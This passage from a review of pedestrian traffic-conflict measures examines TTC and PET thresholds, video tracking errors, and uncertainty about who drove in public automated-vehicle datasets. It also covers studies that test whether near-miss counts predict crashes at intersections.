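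The tool therefore made traffic look safer than it was. The sample contained 399 events with a reported PET between 2 and 3 seconds, but their hand-timed averages were 2.1 to 2.2 seconds. If the reported values were spread evenly over that range and each was 0.33 seconds too long, about 130 of these events would have had a true PET below 2 seconds, raising the number of "critical" conflicts in the sample from 100 to about 230.

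The TTC column is weak evidence of how accurate TTC is. The checkers timed those events as they timed PET, from the moment the first vehicle left a marked point until the second reached it. That interval includes the effect of any braking, whereas TTC at constant velocity does not. For sunny off-peak TTCs under 2 seconds, all four error statistics that the study reports are also identical to those for PET, which suggests a copying mistake.

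The study's checkers looked only at events that the tool had reported, so the number it missed is unknown. Few people were walking during the pandemic, so the results mostly describe vehicles and are less useful for judging pedestrian safety.

### False, missing and repeated encounters

Tracking failures can create encounters that never happened, which is worse than an error of a few tenths of a second in measuring a real one. If a pedestrian on the pavement and another in the road pass close together, the tracking program may swap their identities. If the swap shifts a pedestrian's recorded position by 1 metre between frames, then at 15 frames per second the pedestrian appears to move at 15 metres per second, possibly towards a car. Software that detects a cyclist as both a bicycle and a pedestrian can report a collision between the two.

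Tracking errors can also remove real encounters. If the software loses a pedestrian inside the conflict area, it can't record when the pedestrian left and so can't compute PET. Salah and colleagues point out that identity swaps and broken tracks tend to cluster where road users negotiate who goes first, which is where the conflicts are. A system can therefore have good average tracking scores and still produce poor conflict data. Some programs fill gaps by predicting the hidden person's movement, but the prediction fails if, for example, a pedestrian behind a van stops or turns back.

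Barriers and parked cars also cause errors when they hide only part of a person. If a barrier covers the legs, the lowest visible point is around the waist, and the software may place the pedestrian almost 3 metres too far away, as in the earlier camera example. Smoothing does not remove this error because it is the same in every frame.

Broken tracks also inflate counts of people. In *Extended field testing and enhancement of a portable pedestrian and cyclist detection*, software tested in Georgia, United States, detected road users with 90% to 95% accuracy, but its counts were only 53% accurate. If a study divides conflicts by the number of pedestrians, such an error carries over into the conflict rate.

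The number of conflicts depends on how analysts count groups. When ten people cross together and one driver brakes late, software that examines every pair of road users records ten conflicts. All ten people were at risk, but the ten values are not independent evidence because they come from one driver's mistake. A site near a school could therefore appear far worse than one where people walk alone, even if drivers behave identically. Analysts can report both the number of conflicting pairs and the number of separate events.

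### Who was driving in the public datasets

Several developers of automated vehicles have published recordings from their cars, and researchers use these recordings to compare automated with human driving. But a person may have been driving a car equipped for automated driving when the recording was made.

According to *nuScenes Revisited* (2025), expert drivers drove the cars "non-autonomously" to collect the nuScenes data in Boston and Singapore. Any TTC between a nuScenes car and a pedestrian therefore reflects human driving.

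Lyft's dataset is less clear about who was driving. *One Thousand and One Hours* (Houston, Zuidhof and colleagues, 2020) describes more than 1,000 hours of data from "a fleet of 20 autonomous vehicles" on a fixed route in Palo Alto, California, but that phrase doesn't show whether a person or the system was in control. Karnchanachari and colleagues state that the Lyft data and both releases of Argoverse, another public dataset, combine manual and automated driving. They made a rival dataset using only human drivers, and they give no proportions, but their statement is still a strong reason not to assume that the system was always driving. Yet *Large Car-following Dataset Based on Lyft level-5* (2023) labels the Lyft cars simply as autonomous vehicles. To support a claim about automated driving, a study would have to show that the system was in control during each encounter it counts.

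The choice of recordings also limits what these datasets can show. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) hand-picked 1,000 "interesting" 20-second scenes for *nuScenes*, including some with jaywalkers and other dangerous behaviour, so the share of near misses in them cannot represent ordinary driving. The nuPlan team, by contrast, left out heavy rain and night-time because those conditions would have degraded the data.

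Annotators marked object positions in nuScenes only twice a second. Caesar and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that filling in the positions between annotated frames worked well. But half a second is a long gap in a near miss, because a car at 10 metres per second moves 5 metres in that time and a pedestrian can stop within one step.

### What a study needs to report

Another team can reproduce a TTC or PET only if the study states the choices behind it:

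- the sensor, its position and field of view, the hours and weather of recording, and how the researchers selected sites or scenes;
- the frame rate, the smoothing method and the length of its window;
- measured errors in position and speed, separately for vehicles and pedestrians;
- the footprints, the motion prediction for TTC and the conflict area for PET;
- the threshold, and how far the conflict count changes when the threshold or the measurements shift slightly;
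- the treatment of broken tracks, undefined values and groups;
- the number of false encounters and of missed ones, which requires someone to watch randomly chosen stretches of video as well as the events that the software flagged;
- who or what was driving during each encounter, and whether a safety driver was present.

Written descriptions rarely include every setting of a tracking program, so sharing the trajectories and code is even better. Saunier, Ardö and colleagues (2014) published traffic videos recorded in varied weather and light so that different teams can run their tracking software on the same recordings.

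## Which values are treated as dangerous, and what do they leave out?

Researchers most often treat a time-to-collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds as dangerous. For post-encroachment time (PET), they use thresholds from 1 to 5 seconds. The best-known values come from studies of cars. Most encounters below these values look well controlled to people who watch them on video. A threshold in seconds also leaves out how fast the vehicle was going, how hard it had to brake, and whether the pedestrian had noticed the danger.

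### Origins of the common thresholds

The TTC threshold of 1.5 seconds dates from European research in the 1980s. In *Safety assessment of pedestrian-vehicle interaction at signalized intersections*, Gagliardi, Ferrante and Bella (2024) trace it to a Dutch manual for conflict observers by van der Horst and Kraay (1986), which associated a minimum TTC below 1.5 seconds with danger in urban areas and a PET below 1 second with possibly critical situations. In *Assessing Traffic Safety of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction at Intersections, Mid-Block Crossings and Jaywalking*, Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis credit Hydén's Swedish work instead. A comment in the source code of the traffic simulator SUMO (*MSDevice SSM*) cites van der Horst's 1991 research on how drivers decide when to brake.

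Hydén applied the 1.5-second threshold to time to accident, which is TTC at the moment someone starts to react. Minimum TTC is never higher than time to accident, so more encounters count as conflicts when analysts apply the same threshold to minimum TTC. The polite stop described earlier had a time to accident of 2.70 seconds and a minimum TTC of 1.41 seconds, so it is a conflict only if analysts use minimum TTC.

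Johnsson points out that researchers chose the usual thresholds for both TTC and PET by observing cars. The US Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), free software that searches simulated traffic for conflicts, leaves out pedestrians. The Federal Highway Administration's user manual, *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* (2008), describes a conflict as two vehicles on a collision course. SSAM's default limits are 1.5 seconds for TTC and 5 seconds for PET, and users can change both. SUMO's *SSM Device* gives defaults of 3 seconds for TTC and 2 seconds for PET. The same simulated traffic can therefore produce very different conflict counts in the two programs.

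| Threshold | Where it appears | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| TTC 1.5 s | Dutch manual (1986), SSAM default | urban traffic; simulated vehicles |
| PET 1 s | Dutch manual (1986) | urban traffic |
| PET 1.5 s | Fu and others (2018), for dangerous conflicts | pedestrians at crossings without signals |
| PET 3 s | Lord (1996), for all conflicts | pedestrians and left-turning vehicles at signals |
| PET 5 s | SSAM default, used together with TTC | simulated vehicles |

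Pedestrian researchers have not agreed on a threshold either. Gagliardi and colleagues list PET thresholds of 2.32, 2.64 and 4.87 seconds for what the original researchers all called "hard" interactions. Orfanou and colleagues found time advantage thresholds ranging from 2 to 10 seconds, and suggest that suitable values depend on traffic mix, street design and local behaviour. Differences in measurement probably contribute too, since the choice of conflict area alone can change PET by more than a second.

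The number of encounters treated as dangerous depends heavily on the threshold. Johnsson counted 1,251 encounters between right-turning motor vehicles and cyclists over one day at each of six intersections in Denmark and the Netherlands. PET was 5 seconds or less in 96% of them, 3 seconds or less in 92%, and 1 second or less in 23%. Minimum TTC was 1.5 seconds or less in only 2%. Researchers often use the two Dutch thresholds, a PET of 1 second and a minimum TTC of 1.5 seconds, side by side, but the PET threshold selected about ten times as many encounters.

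Strict (low) TTC thresholds depend less on predicted movement, because road users have less time to do something unexpected. Islam and Das (2026), in *HERMES*, cite a study by Chen and others in which TTC performed worse when predicting more than about two seconds ahead. But a strict threshold leaves few events to analyse. At the six intersections, only 28 encounters in a day had a minimum TTC of 1.5 seconds or less.

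### A threshold that rises with speed

Observers using the Swedish conflict technique read a conflict's severity from a diagram with time to accident on one axis and speed on the other. Curves divide the diagram into numbered severity levels, and conflicts above level 26 count as serious. The same time to accident is graded as more severe at a higher speed, so a faster driver's conflict can count as serious with more time left.

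In a simplified version, a conflict counts as serious when the braking needed (speed divided by twice the time to accident) exceeds a set rate. The last column shows the threshold for a rate of 4.6 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Braking needed with 1.5 s left | Threshold at equal braking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.8 m/s² | 0.9 s |
| 50 km/h | 4.6 m/s² | 1.5 s |
| 70 km/h | 6.5 m/s² | 2.1 s |

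A second reason for including speed, according to *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*, is that a pedestrian's injuries depend on how fast the vehicle is going at impact. The diagram accounts for this only partly, because it uses the speed when evasive action starts rather than the speed at which a collision would have happened.

The technique uses the speed of whoever takes evasive action first, which is a weakness when that is the pedestrian. If a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h jumps back from a car travelling at 50 km/h, the observer enters 5 km/h in the diagram. If both react at once, the observer works out a severity level for each and keeps the lower one. Presumably, a collision is considered easy to avoid if either of them could easily have avoided it. However, the rule can give a mild grade to an encounter in which a fast car would have hit the pedestrian if they had reacted slightly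 later.

### What observers consider dangerous

Johnsson's thesis tests whether low TTC and PET values match human judgement, using video from 15 signalised intersections. The encounters included turning motor vehicles meeting both cyclists and pedestrians. For one day at each site, the researchers recorded the paths of everyone involved in an encounter and computed TTC and PET for every encounter. For about three weeks at each site, observers were told to pick out events that seemed risky, dangerous or out of control, and to include doubtful cases. The researchers computed TTC and PET only for the events they picked.

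The two sets never agreed, although the researchers expected them to once the threshold was strict enough, since observers should notice nearly all of the most severe events. The table gives the number of events per day at an average site.

| Threshold | Chosen by observers | All encounters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC < 3 s | 1.6 | 35.5 | 22 |
| TTC < 2 s | 1.3 | 9.9 | 8 |
| TTC < 1.5 s | 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
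| TTC < 1 s | 0.2 | 1.4 | 7 |
| PET < 3 s | 2.9 | 166.1 | 57 |
| PET < 2 s | 2.7 | 124.9 | 46 |
| PET < 1.5 s | 2.2 | 80.7 | 37 |
| PET < 1 s | 1.3 | 31.0 | 24 |

About one in five encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds seemed dangerous to observers, compared with one in 37 for PET. The counts for the lowest TTCs are small (1.4 a day, or 21 events over 15 days), but the PET counts are large enough that chance cannot explain the difference. Some Polish observers misunderstood their instructions and included many mild events, so the true gap may be wider.

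One possible explanation was that the observers had been too cautious about reporting events. To check this, the researchers watched the encounters from the one-day set that had a TTC or PET below 1.5 seconds and discussed them with experts. Some looked dangerous, but in far more the road users were in full control and there was hardly any apparent risk of a collision. Most of the events that observers reported as dangerous had low values, but so did many more encounters that were not dangerous.

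The experts were also judging by eye, so their review does not prove that the extra encounters were safe. People agree well on which events look severe, but they could all miss the same dangers. For example, the runner described earlier, who gets clear 4 metres ahead of a moving car, might look composed to all of them.

TTC can also miss events that observers would include. Johnsson could compute it for only 35% of the situations, because the rest had no collision course. Laureshyn, De Ceunynck and colleagues (2017) note in *In search of the severity dimension of traffic events* that most events trained observers record as collision courses have a small time margin when measured precisely. Drivers seem to make the same approximation, since Svensson noticed that those about to miss each other narrowly took evasive action as if they were going to collide.

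### TTC, PET or both: a comparison in Rome

Gagliardi and colleagues compared three rules for identifying conflicts, using 270 encounters between turning drivers and pedestrians at three signalised intersections in Rome. Under the first rule, an encounter was a conflict if TTC was at most 1.5 seconds; under the second, if PET was at most 1 second; and under the third, if both were true.

The researchers checked the rules against a more elaborate method by Ni and others (2016), which first sorts encounters by how their time measures change. If the values are lowest in the middle of the encounter, only TTC must be below its threshold for the encounter to count as a conflict. If the values keep falling until the end, a sign that neither person reacted, only PET must be below its threshold. In all other cases, both must be below their thresholds. The researchers found 100 conflicts with this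 method.

| Rule | Conflicts found | Also found by Ni's method | Extra | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC ≤ 1.5 s | 157 | 99 | 58 | 1 |
| PET ≤ 1 s | 116 | 97 | 19 | 3 |
| Both | 87 | 87 | 0 | 13 |

Gagliardi and colleagues conclude that PET is the best of the three for a city that wants an affordable method. But Ni's method uses the same two thresholds, so the comparison measures how closely a simple rule matches a complicated one, not how well it detects danger. The combined rule could not have found any conflicts that Ni's method missed, because Ni's method always counts an encounter below both thresholds as a conflict.

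The poor result for TTC may come from the formula. The researchers computed the arrival or clearing time of each road user and took the later time. This is closer to T2, the predicted arrival time of the second road user, than to Hayward's TTC, and it gives low values to some people who were never on a collision course. The paper also gives two different counts of the right turns it covers at one intersection, 70 in one table and 120 in another.

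Johnsson's results suggest the opposite ranking, since TTC matched human judgement much better than PET did. Of the two comparisons, Johnsson's is more informative about danger because the observers did not use TTC or PET to choose events. In Rome, Ni's method also classed 37% of all encounters as conflicts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that conflicts are exceptional.

### What a value in seconds leaves out

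A TTC threshold treats encounters with the same TTC as equally dangerous, even when the impact speeds would differ. Suppose two drivers, one travelling at 30 km/h and the other at 50 km/h, each have a TTC of 1.5 seconds to a pedestrian standing in the road. If each takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the slower driver hits the pedestrian at 12 km/h and the faster one at 35 km/h, with almost nine times the kinetic energy.

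The risk of death rises even more steeply than energy. Laureshyn and colleagues cite a rule of thumb by Joksch (1993) that the share of two-vehicle collisions in which someone dies grows with the fourth power of Delta-V, a road user's change in velocity during the crash. Doubling Delta-V would multiply that share by 16. The rule describes people inside vehicles, who have bodywork and seat belts to protect them, so researchers cannot use it to estimate a pedestrian's probability of death at a given speed. For that, they need a curve fitted to crashes in which vehicles hit pedestrians.

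The same TTC can describe a manageable situation or an unavoidable crash, depending on the tyres, the road, the vehicle's load and the reaction time. A driver travelling at 50 km/h with a TTC of 1.5 seconds can stop by braking at 4.6 metres per second squared, but only by starting at once. After a reaction time of 1 second, the driver would need to brake at 13.9 metres per second squared, which is beyond an ordinary car. A vehicle that can manage only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road would hit the pedestrian even if it braked immediately.

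Minimum TTC and PET can make an encounter look harmless when skilful evasive action prevented a collision. Counting evasive actions instead creates other problems. A pedestrian may run to escape a car, to catch a bus, or to clear the way politely for a driver. Two people who pass within centimetres without seeing each other take no evasive action, so the count misses them.

TTC does not account for a pedestrian's age or awareness. If two pedestrians are standing in a car's path with a TTC of 1.2 seconds, each may need to move 1.2 metres to get clear. If both start immediately, this takes 0.86 seconds at 1.4 metres per second but 1.33 seconds at 0.9 metres per second, so the car hits the slower one. A pedestrian reading a phone might not move at all. TTC is the same in all three cases, and it also ignores the greater fragility of an older body.

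Older people may compensate by leaving larger margins. In the Rome data on right turns, the odds of a PET of 1 second or less fell by about 40% from each age group to the next (25 and under, 26 to 65, and over 65). The evidence is weak, since the confidence interval just includes no difference. If the pattern is real, a crossing used mainly by older people could have few conflicts even though a collision there would be especially harmful.

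### Measures that add braking, speed or the pedestrian's reaction

Johnsson compared existing measures by whether they covered the initial conditions, evasive action and the risk of injury. Only the Dutch and British conflict techniques and the Pedestrian Risk Index covered all three. The conflict techniques rely on an observer's judgement, which is hard to automate, and the index works only in a narrow setting. Researchers have proposed several other measures that fill one or two of the gaps.

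#### Deceleration to safety time

Hupfer (1997) proposed deceleration to safety time, the braking a driver needs to get off a collision course. In the earlier crossing example, the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, TTC is 1.97 seconds, and the pedestrian will be clear of the car's path after 3.36 seconds. To arrive no earlier than that, the driver must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second with the same TTC, the required deceleration would be 3.7. If the driver of the slower car waited another second before braking, it would be 5.2.

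The measure reflects both speed and delay, and an analyst can compare it with how hard a vehicle can brake on a dry or wet road. Hupfer set six thresholds to grade the urgency of the driver's action. However, the measure assumes that only the driver responds, so it does not account for a pedestrian who could easily step back. It also does not account for injury. Johnsson's review of literature up to 2015 found no study that had checked any deceleration measure against crashes.

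Some researchers combine PET with vehicle speed. Orfanou and colleagues list one scheme that rates an encounter as high risk if PET is at most 1.5 seconds and speed is at least 48 km/h, and as moderate risk if PET is 1.5 to 3 seconds and speed is 32 to 48 km/h. An encounter with a PET of 1 second at 40 km/h fits neither of these categories, nor the scheme's two milder ones. Combining the two measures therefore also requires a rule for weighing PET against speed.

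#### Extended Delta-V

Laureshyn and colleagues tried to provide such a rule. They begin with the Delta-V that would result if the two road users collided and moved on together. For a pedestrian hit by a car, it is

Δ*v* = *m*_car ÷ (*m*_car + *m*_ped) × √(*v*_car² + *v*_ped² − 2 *v*_car *v*_ped cos *α*)

where *m* stands for mass, *v* for speed and *α* for the angle between their directions. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian crossing at right angles, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 9.6 metres per second and the car's by 0.5.

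SSAM already calculated a Delta-V from the speeds at the moment of minimum TTC. Laureshyn and colleagues object that this calculation requires a collision course and ignores how close the collision was. An encounter with several seconds to spare can get the same Delta-V as one with less than a second.

Their own measure, Extended Delta-V, uses the lowest T2 in the encounter, which does not require a collision course. It assumes constant braking during that time and calculates Delta-V from the remaining speed. With a T2 of 1 second and assumed braking of 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 10 metres per second slows to 6, and the pedestrian's Extended Delta-V is 5.9. With the same T2 and braking, a car travelling at 15 metres per second gives a higher value, 10.6.

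The result depends strongly on the assumed braking. At 8 metres per second squared, the two scores fall to 2.3 and 6.8. The car's mass hardly affects the pedestrian's Delta-V, because any car is much heavier than a person. Replacing a 1,000-kilogram car with a 2,500-kilogram one raises Delta-V by only 4%, so the measure is close to an estimate of impact speed. It leaves out bonnet height, the pedestrian's age and the fall onto the road. Laureshyn and colleagues found that it seemed good at selecting the most severe events, but their case study covered only vehicles turning left across other vehicles.

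#### The Pedestrian Risk Index

Cafiso and others (2011) designed the Pedestrian Risk Index for zebra crossings. It uses the time a vehicle needs to reach the crossing, the driver's reaction time and the vehicle's braking capacity to estimate both the risk of a collision and its severity. It resembles the calculation above, in which two drivers with the same TTC hit a pedestrian at 12 and 35 km/h.

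The index addresses TTC's most important omissions, but it assumes a general reaction time and braking rate for drivers instead of measuring those of the person in the car. It also doesn't account for anything the pedestrian does to escape. Johnsson found no study that had validated it.

#### Changes in step frequency

Tageldin and Sayed (2016) suggested looking for sudden changes in the frequency and length of pedestrians' steps. Someone who sees a car at the last moment may break into a run, shorten a step or stop. These changes can reveal a fright that the car's movements do not, especially if the driver never brakes.

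Measuring them requires detailed video with very little smoothing. The measure also cannot distinguish fear from haste, and it does not detect danger to pedestrians who never notice the car. Johnsson found no validation study for this measure either.

### Probabilities instead of fixed thresholds

Another approach is to use the data to determine which values are unusual. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) describes the choice of threshold as a bottleneck in conflict analysis and estimates thresholds from profiles of several conflict measures. It says extreme value theory has already replaced many arbitrary thresholds with statistical ones. A statistical threshold marks the point where values become unusual, but encounters may become dangerous at a different point.

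*A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) defines a conflict as an event that is extreme for its context. The method describes the situation, estimates how close road users normally come to each other there, and calculates how extreme the observed closeness is. A car passing 1 metre from a pedestrian might be ordinary at walking pace in a car park but very unusual at 50 km/h. The same method can cover following, side-by-side and crossing movements, which would otherwise need separate measures and thresholds.

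This approach works less well where dangerous behaviour is normal. If most drivers on a street pass close to pedestrians at high speed, a model trained on that street would classify those passes as typical. Training on many streets reduces the problem, but the analyst still has to decide how improbable an encounter must be to count as a conflict.

Islam and Das estimated the probability of a conflict for a whole scene instead of one pair of road users. Their neural network represents vehicles and pedestrians as points in a graph and includes safety measures in the links between them. It can therefore account for how a driver braking for one pedestrian affects the car behind. They evaluated it on 109,028 short sequences from one signalised intersection. When set to give false alarms in 5% of the sequences without a conflict, it detected 95.7% of those with one.

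At a second, similar intersection, the system still detected 91.5% of conflicts at the same false-alarm rate without further training. But a score that also reflects how many alarms are correct fell from 0.94 to 0.78. If only one sequence in a hundred contained a conflict, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about five false alarms for every conflict detected. These scores measure agreement with the conflict labels in the data, so they cannot show whether the labelled events were the ones most likely to injure a pedestrian.

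## Do places with more near misses have more crashes?

Most studies that compare sites find more crashes where there are more near misses, but few separate out pedestrians, and busy places have more near misses and more crashes. In a detailed test on cyclists, a plain count of encounters predicted crashes about as well as any count of low time-to-collision (TTC) or post-encroachment time (PET) values.

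### What makes a measure valid

A surrogate measure is valid to the extent that it reflects how safe a place is. Johnsson treats this as a matter of degree that depends on what the measure is for. An engineer may want it to:

- predict how many crashes a site will have;
- rank sites from the safest to the most dangerous;
- show whether a change made a site safer, or which of two designs is safer.

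Suppose three crossings average 1, 2 and 4 pedestrian crashes per decade. Conflict counts of 10, 20 and 40 a day would predict crashes well. Counts of 10, 12 and 13 would rank the crossings correctly, but they would make the worst one look only 30% more dangerous than the best, when it has four times as many crashes. Some measures can rank sites but don't detect changes in danger at a given site. For example, a count of pedestrians would probably rank busy crossings above quiet ones, but it would not fall when a speed hump slowed the cars.

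*In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users* (Johnsson, Laureshyn and De Ceunynck, 2018) distinguishes product validation, which compares the number of conflicts with the number of crashes, from process validation, which examines whether near misses and crashes develop in the same way. The paper identifies only two attempts at process validation. In Sweden, Hydén compared conflicts and crashes by speed and time to accident. Van der Horst and others (2007) compared crashes filmed at four locations over 22 months with conflicts from 24 hours of observation, but only for motor vehicles.

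Product validation has a statistical ceiling because crash counts vary by chance. Researchers often report R², the share of the variation in crashes that a straight-line relation with the measure accounts for. Suppose sites average *μ* crashes during a study, and their true long-run numbers vary between sites with variance *σ*². If crashes happen independently, a perfect measure, equal to each site's true number, would reach only

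R² = *σ*² ÷ (*σ*² + *μ*)

Suppose sites average one crash each, their expected crash counts have a standard deviation of 0.5, and chance variation follows a Poisson distribution. Even a measure that captured every site's expected count perfectly would then have an R² of only about 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.20. A low R² may therefore be due more to chance variation in the crash data than to a flaw in the measure.

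To reduce the noise in crash counts, researchers often compare conflicts with expected crashes, which they estimate from a model fitted to many similar sites. These models usually predict crashes from traffic volumes, so any measure that increases with traffic will correlate with the predictions, whether or not it identifies danger.

### What studies up to 2015 found

Johnsson, Laureshyn and De Ceunynck reviewed 239 publications that observed traffic at fixed sites. Almost all the validation studies among them found a significant correlation between conflicts and crashes, whichever measure they used. The reviewers could not obtain another 177 documents that looked relevant, and studies that find no correlation may be less likely to be published.

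Little of this evidence concerns pedestrians. Four of the five studies that tested measures based on TTC included pedestrians or cyclists, but two of those four used the same older data, in which only 4.6% of conflicts involved a pedestrian or cyclist, so their results mostly describe motor vehicles. Seven publications tested PET, but Johnsson lists only one as including pedestrians or cyclists. The three large studies of the American conflict technique and the three British studies did not include pedestrians or cyclists.

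The reviewers describe at least three validation studies that covered pedestrians, although they call Lord (1996) the only one focused on them. Shbeeb (2000) tested the Swedish conflict technique on pedestrians, and van der Horst and others (2016) tested the Dutch technique in a study with a large pedestrian component. Both studies reported a significant relation between conflicts and crashes. But the Swedish technique combines time to accident with speed, and the Dutch one adds an observer's judgement, so neither result validates minimum TTC or PET used alone.

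The review also describes two standards for how well conflicts should predict crashes. Migletz and others (1985) considered conflicts good enough because they estimated expected crashes at least as well as past crash records did. Güttinger argued that conflicts should predict crashes better than both exposure and residents' opinions of how safe their streets are. Most published correlations do not meet Güttinger's standard, because exposure alone could explain them.

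### Left-turning drivers and pedestrians in Hamilton

Lord studied pedestrians and left-turning vehicles at eight signalised sites in Hamilton, Ontario, some at T-intersections and others at four-way intersections. Observers used a laptop to record times along the paths of pedestrians and vehicles, with a separate program for each type of road user. They also recorded any conflicts they saw.

Lord counted conflicts under several definitions and compared the counts with the number of pedestrian crashes that a model predicted from traffic flows. Conflicts based on TTC correlated with the predicted crashes, but those based on PET did not, and Lord dropped PET from the rest of the study. The comparison therefore does not support the 3-second PET limit that later researchers cite from Lord.

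With eight sites, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Lord's result for PET is therefore better evidence against a strong relation than against a weak one. Exposure could explain some or all of the correlation for TTC, because both the conflicts and the expected crashes depend on how many people walk and drive through each site.

A second comparison in the study is less open to this objection. Lord found a higher conflict rate at T-intersections than at four-way ones. In earlier crash models for the same city, T-intersections were also more dangerous to people on foot, at least where more than 100 pedestrians crossed per hour. The conflict rates therefore agreed with the crash models on which type of intersection was more dangerous, but could not establish how much more dangerous it was.

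### Nine Scandinavian intersections

Johnsson planned a much larger test with pedestrians and cyclists at all 26 of the European intersections filmed for the thesis, but the records contained too few crashes. Even with similar intersections added, the Scandinavian data contained only 13 injury crashes between turning vehicles and pedestrians at 165 sites over about eight years, an average of about one per site per century. There were 86 such crashes involving cyclists.

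Data from all the countries could not be combined because crash reporting differed between them. In one model of crashes between right-turning vehicles and cyclists, a Belgian site had 8% of the crashes of a Swedish site with the same traffic. Johnsson therefore limited the validation to cyclists at nine intersections in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. A separate model for pedestrians gave no statistically significant result, so the findings reported below from this study do not directly validate any measure of pedestrian safety.

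Johnsson first fitted a crash model to the larger set of Scandinavian sites:

expected crashes = constant × (motor vehicles per day)^0.80 × (cyclists per day)^0.60 × country factor

Doubling the number of cyclists raises the predicted number of crashes by about 52%. Johnsson then combined the prediction for each of the nine sites with the crashes recorded there, so that the estimate reflects both traffic and local conditions. The near misses came from video covering one day of traffic. To compute TTC, the software assumed that each road user would keep their current speed along the path they actually took.

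The table compares daily counts with expected crashes. Johnsson also labels the encounter figures R², but one is negative, and they match correlation coefficients (r) calculated from the site values. The last column gives the R² calculated from the published site values.

| Daily count | Correlation with encounters (r) | Reported R² with expected crashes | R² from published site values |
|---|---|---|---|
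| Encounters | – | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| TTC below 4 s | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| TTC below 3 s | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| TTC below 2 s | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| TTC below 1.5 s | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| PET below 5 s | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| PET below 3 s | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| PET below 2 s | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| PET below 1 s | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

On the reported figures, no TTC threshold predicted crashes as well as a plain count of encounters. Counting only encounters with a PET below 5 seconds did slightly better than the plain count, but almost every encounter qualified. The correlation with crashes nearly vanished at 1.5 seconds for TTC and 1 second for PET, even though stricter thresholds should select events closer to a crash and therefore correlate better. Johnsson calls the result discouraging and suspects that the correlations at lenient thresholds come mainly from exposure.

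The published site values are more favourable to TTC. They give an R² of 0.66 for TTC below 3 seconds and only 0.35 for encounters, which would mean that TTC helps predict crashes beyond what exposure alone can. The thesis does not explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, the strictest thresholds failed to predict crashes.

Two Swedish intersections largely determine the result either way. They had 3.14 and 2.79 expected crashes a year, while the other seven sites had between 0.11 and 0.69. Without those two, the R² for TTC below 3 seconds falls to 0.04. The third Swedish site had the most encounters, 369 a day, but only 0.11 expected crashes a year. One of the two dangerous sites had fewer encounters, 310 a day, but about 29 times as many expected crashes. Counting encounters would therefore rank these two sites in the wrong order. Counting events with TTC below 3 seconds ranks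 them correctly but greatly understates the difference, with 35 events at the safer site and 53 at the more dangerous one.

### Too lenient or too strict

Johnsson's results show why choosing a threshold is difficult. Event counts under a lenient threshold measure little more than exposure, but a TTC limit of 1.5 seconds left only about 17 events a day across all nine sites, or one to three at each.

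Counts this small can vary widely by chance. If a site averages two events a day, about 14% of days will have none and another 14% will have four or more. To measure a site's average to within about 20%, an analyst needs around 25 events, which would take almost two weeks. One day of video is therefore too little to use a threshold of TTC below 1.5 seconds, and the poor result for that threshold does not show that it is wrong.

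A likely reason for the result for PET below 1 second is that many of the events were harmless, like most of the encounters with low values that experts reviewed on video. Too little data cannot explain the result, because the nine sites had about 260 events a day with PET below 1 second.

The comparison also favoured encounters, because the crash model used traffic volumes and encounters depend closely on them. A measure that detected danger well but was less closely tied to traffic would be at a disadvantage. Combining the model's predictions with recorded crashes reduces this bias but does not remove it.

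### Conflicts per encounter

Dividing conflicts by encounters removes much of the effect of exposure. The result estimates risk, or how often an encounter becomes a conflict. Johnsson compared each country's average with the crash model, which gives the number of crashes at sites with equal traffic.

| Country | Modelled crashes relative to Sweden | Encounters with TTC below 3 s | Encounters with PET below 1 s |
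|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.18 | 9% | 31% |
| Norway | 0.89 | 16% | 21% |
| Sweden | 1.00 | 17% | 7% |

TTC ranked the countries in the same order as the model, while PET reversed that order. This suggests that TTC contains some information about risk beyond exposure. But Norway and Sweden hardly differ in the model, so the test mostly depends on whether Denmark has the lowest value, which would happen by chance one time in three. Denmark's low crash figure could also be partly due to under-reporting, which Johnsson identified as a serious problem when comparing European countries.

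### Relative validity

Because crash numbers are hard to obtain, Johnsson proposes a less demanding test of relative validity. A measure passes if it correctly shows which of two designs is safer, even if it does not show how much safer. The researcher picks two designs whose safety ranking is known from earlier work, then checks whether conflicts per encounter give the same ranking. If several thresholds pass, Johnsson recommends the one that selects the most events, because it needs the shortest observation period.

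Johnsson compared encounters between right-turning vehicles and cyclists at three Danish intersections with painted cycle lanes and three Dutch ones with separated cycle crossings. Earlier research suggested that the separated crossings were less safe, and drivers also turned faster at the Dutch sites. A valid measure should therefore have given more conflicts per encounter there.

| Threshold | Danish sites | Dutch sites | p-value |
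|---|---|---|---|
| TTC ≤ 3 s | 8% | 29% | 0.01 |
| TTC ≤ 1.5 s | 1% | 3% | 0.13 |
| PET ≤ 3 s | 95% | 90% | 0.07 |
| PET ≤ 1 s | 29% | 18% | 0.03 |

TTC gave the expected ranking at every threshold, though at 1.5 seconds the difference could easily be due to chance. PET gave the opposite ranking, and the difference was statistically significant at 1 second. Slower turning may explain this, because drivers moving at walking pace can pass close to a cyclist without much danger.

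The known ranking is uncertain because, as Johnsson notes, high-quality evidence on cycle crossing designs is scarce, although the evidence that lower speeds improve safety is much better. TTC's two successes are also not independent, because the Scandinavian comparison used the same Danish intersections. Time to accident, computed with the software that detects evasive actions, gave the opposite ranking. It averaged 1.3 to 1.7 seconds at the Danish sites and 2.3 to 2.5 at the Dutch ones, which makes the Danish conflicts look more urgent. That comparison covered only 89 events, and poor camera angles at two Danish sites may have distorted it.

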